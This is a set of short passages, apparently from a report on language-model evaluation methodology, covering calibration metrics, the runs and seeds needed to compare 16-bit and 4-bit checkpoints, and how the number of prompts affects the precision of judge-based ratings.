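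Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense reply that calibration metrics need only a confidence score and a right-or-wrong mark for each question, and that most benchmarks already provide both. Their argument is strong for multiple-choice tests, where the model already computes the letter probabilities and the evaluator only has to save them. It is weaker for stated confidence, which takes an extra request, and for open-ended answers, where researchers have not yet agreed on how to define confidence and correctness.

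Reruns, crossed designs and extra seeds add work, but many decisions don't need all of them. The company plans to deploy one particular checkpoint, so its main question needs only two runs of the 16-bit model and one of the 4-bit model, a total of 24,000 one-letter answers. It would need extra seeds only to make a claim about RLHF as a method, and the crossed design only to find out whether tuning made the model more fragile.

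Precision also depends on the number of prompts. Kaplan's September study got an interval of ±0.11 rating points from 220 prompts. According to the study's calculations, 70 prompts would have given ±0.2, and ±0.05 would have required about 1,100. A better judge would have done little to reduce the number of prompts needed, because the judge accounted for only 8% to 12% of the variance and most of the rest came from the models' randomness.
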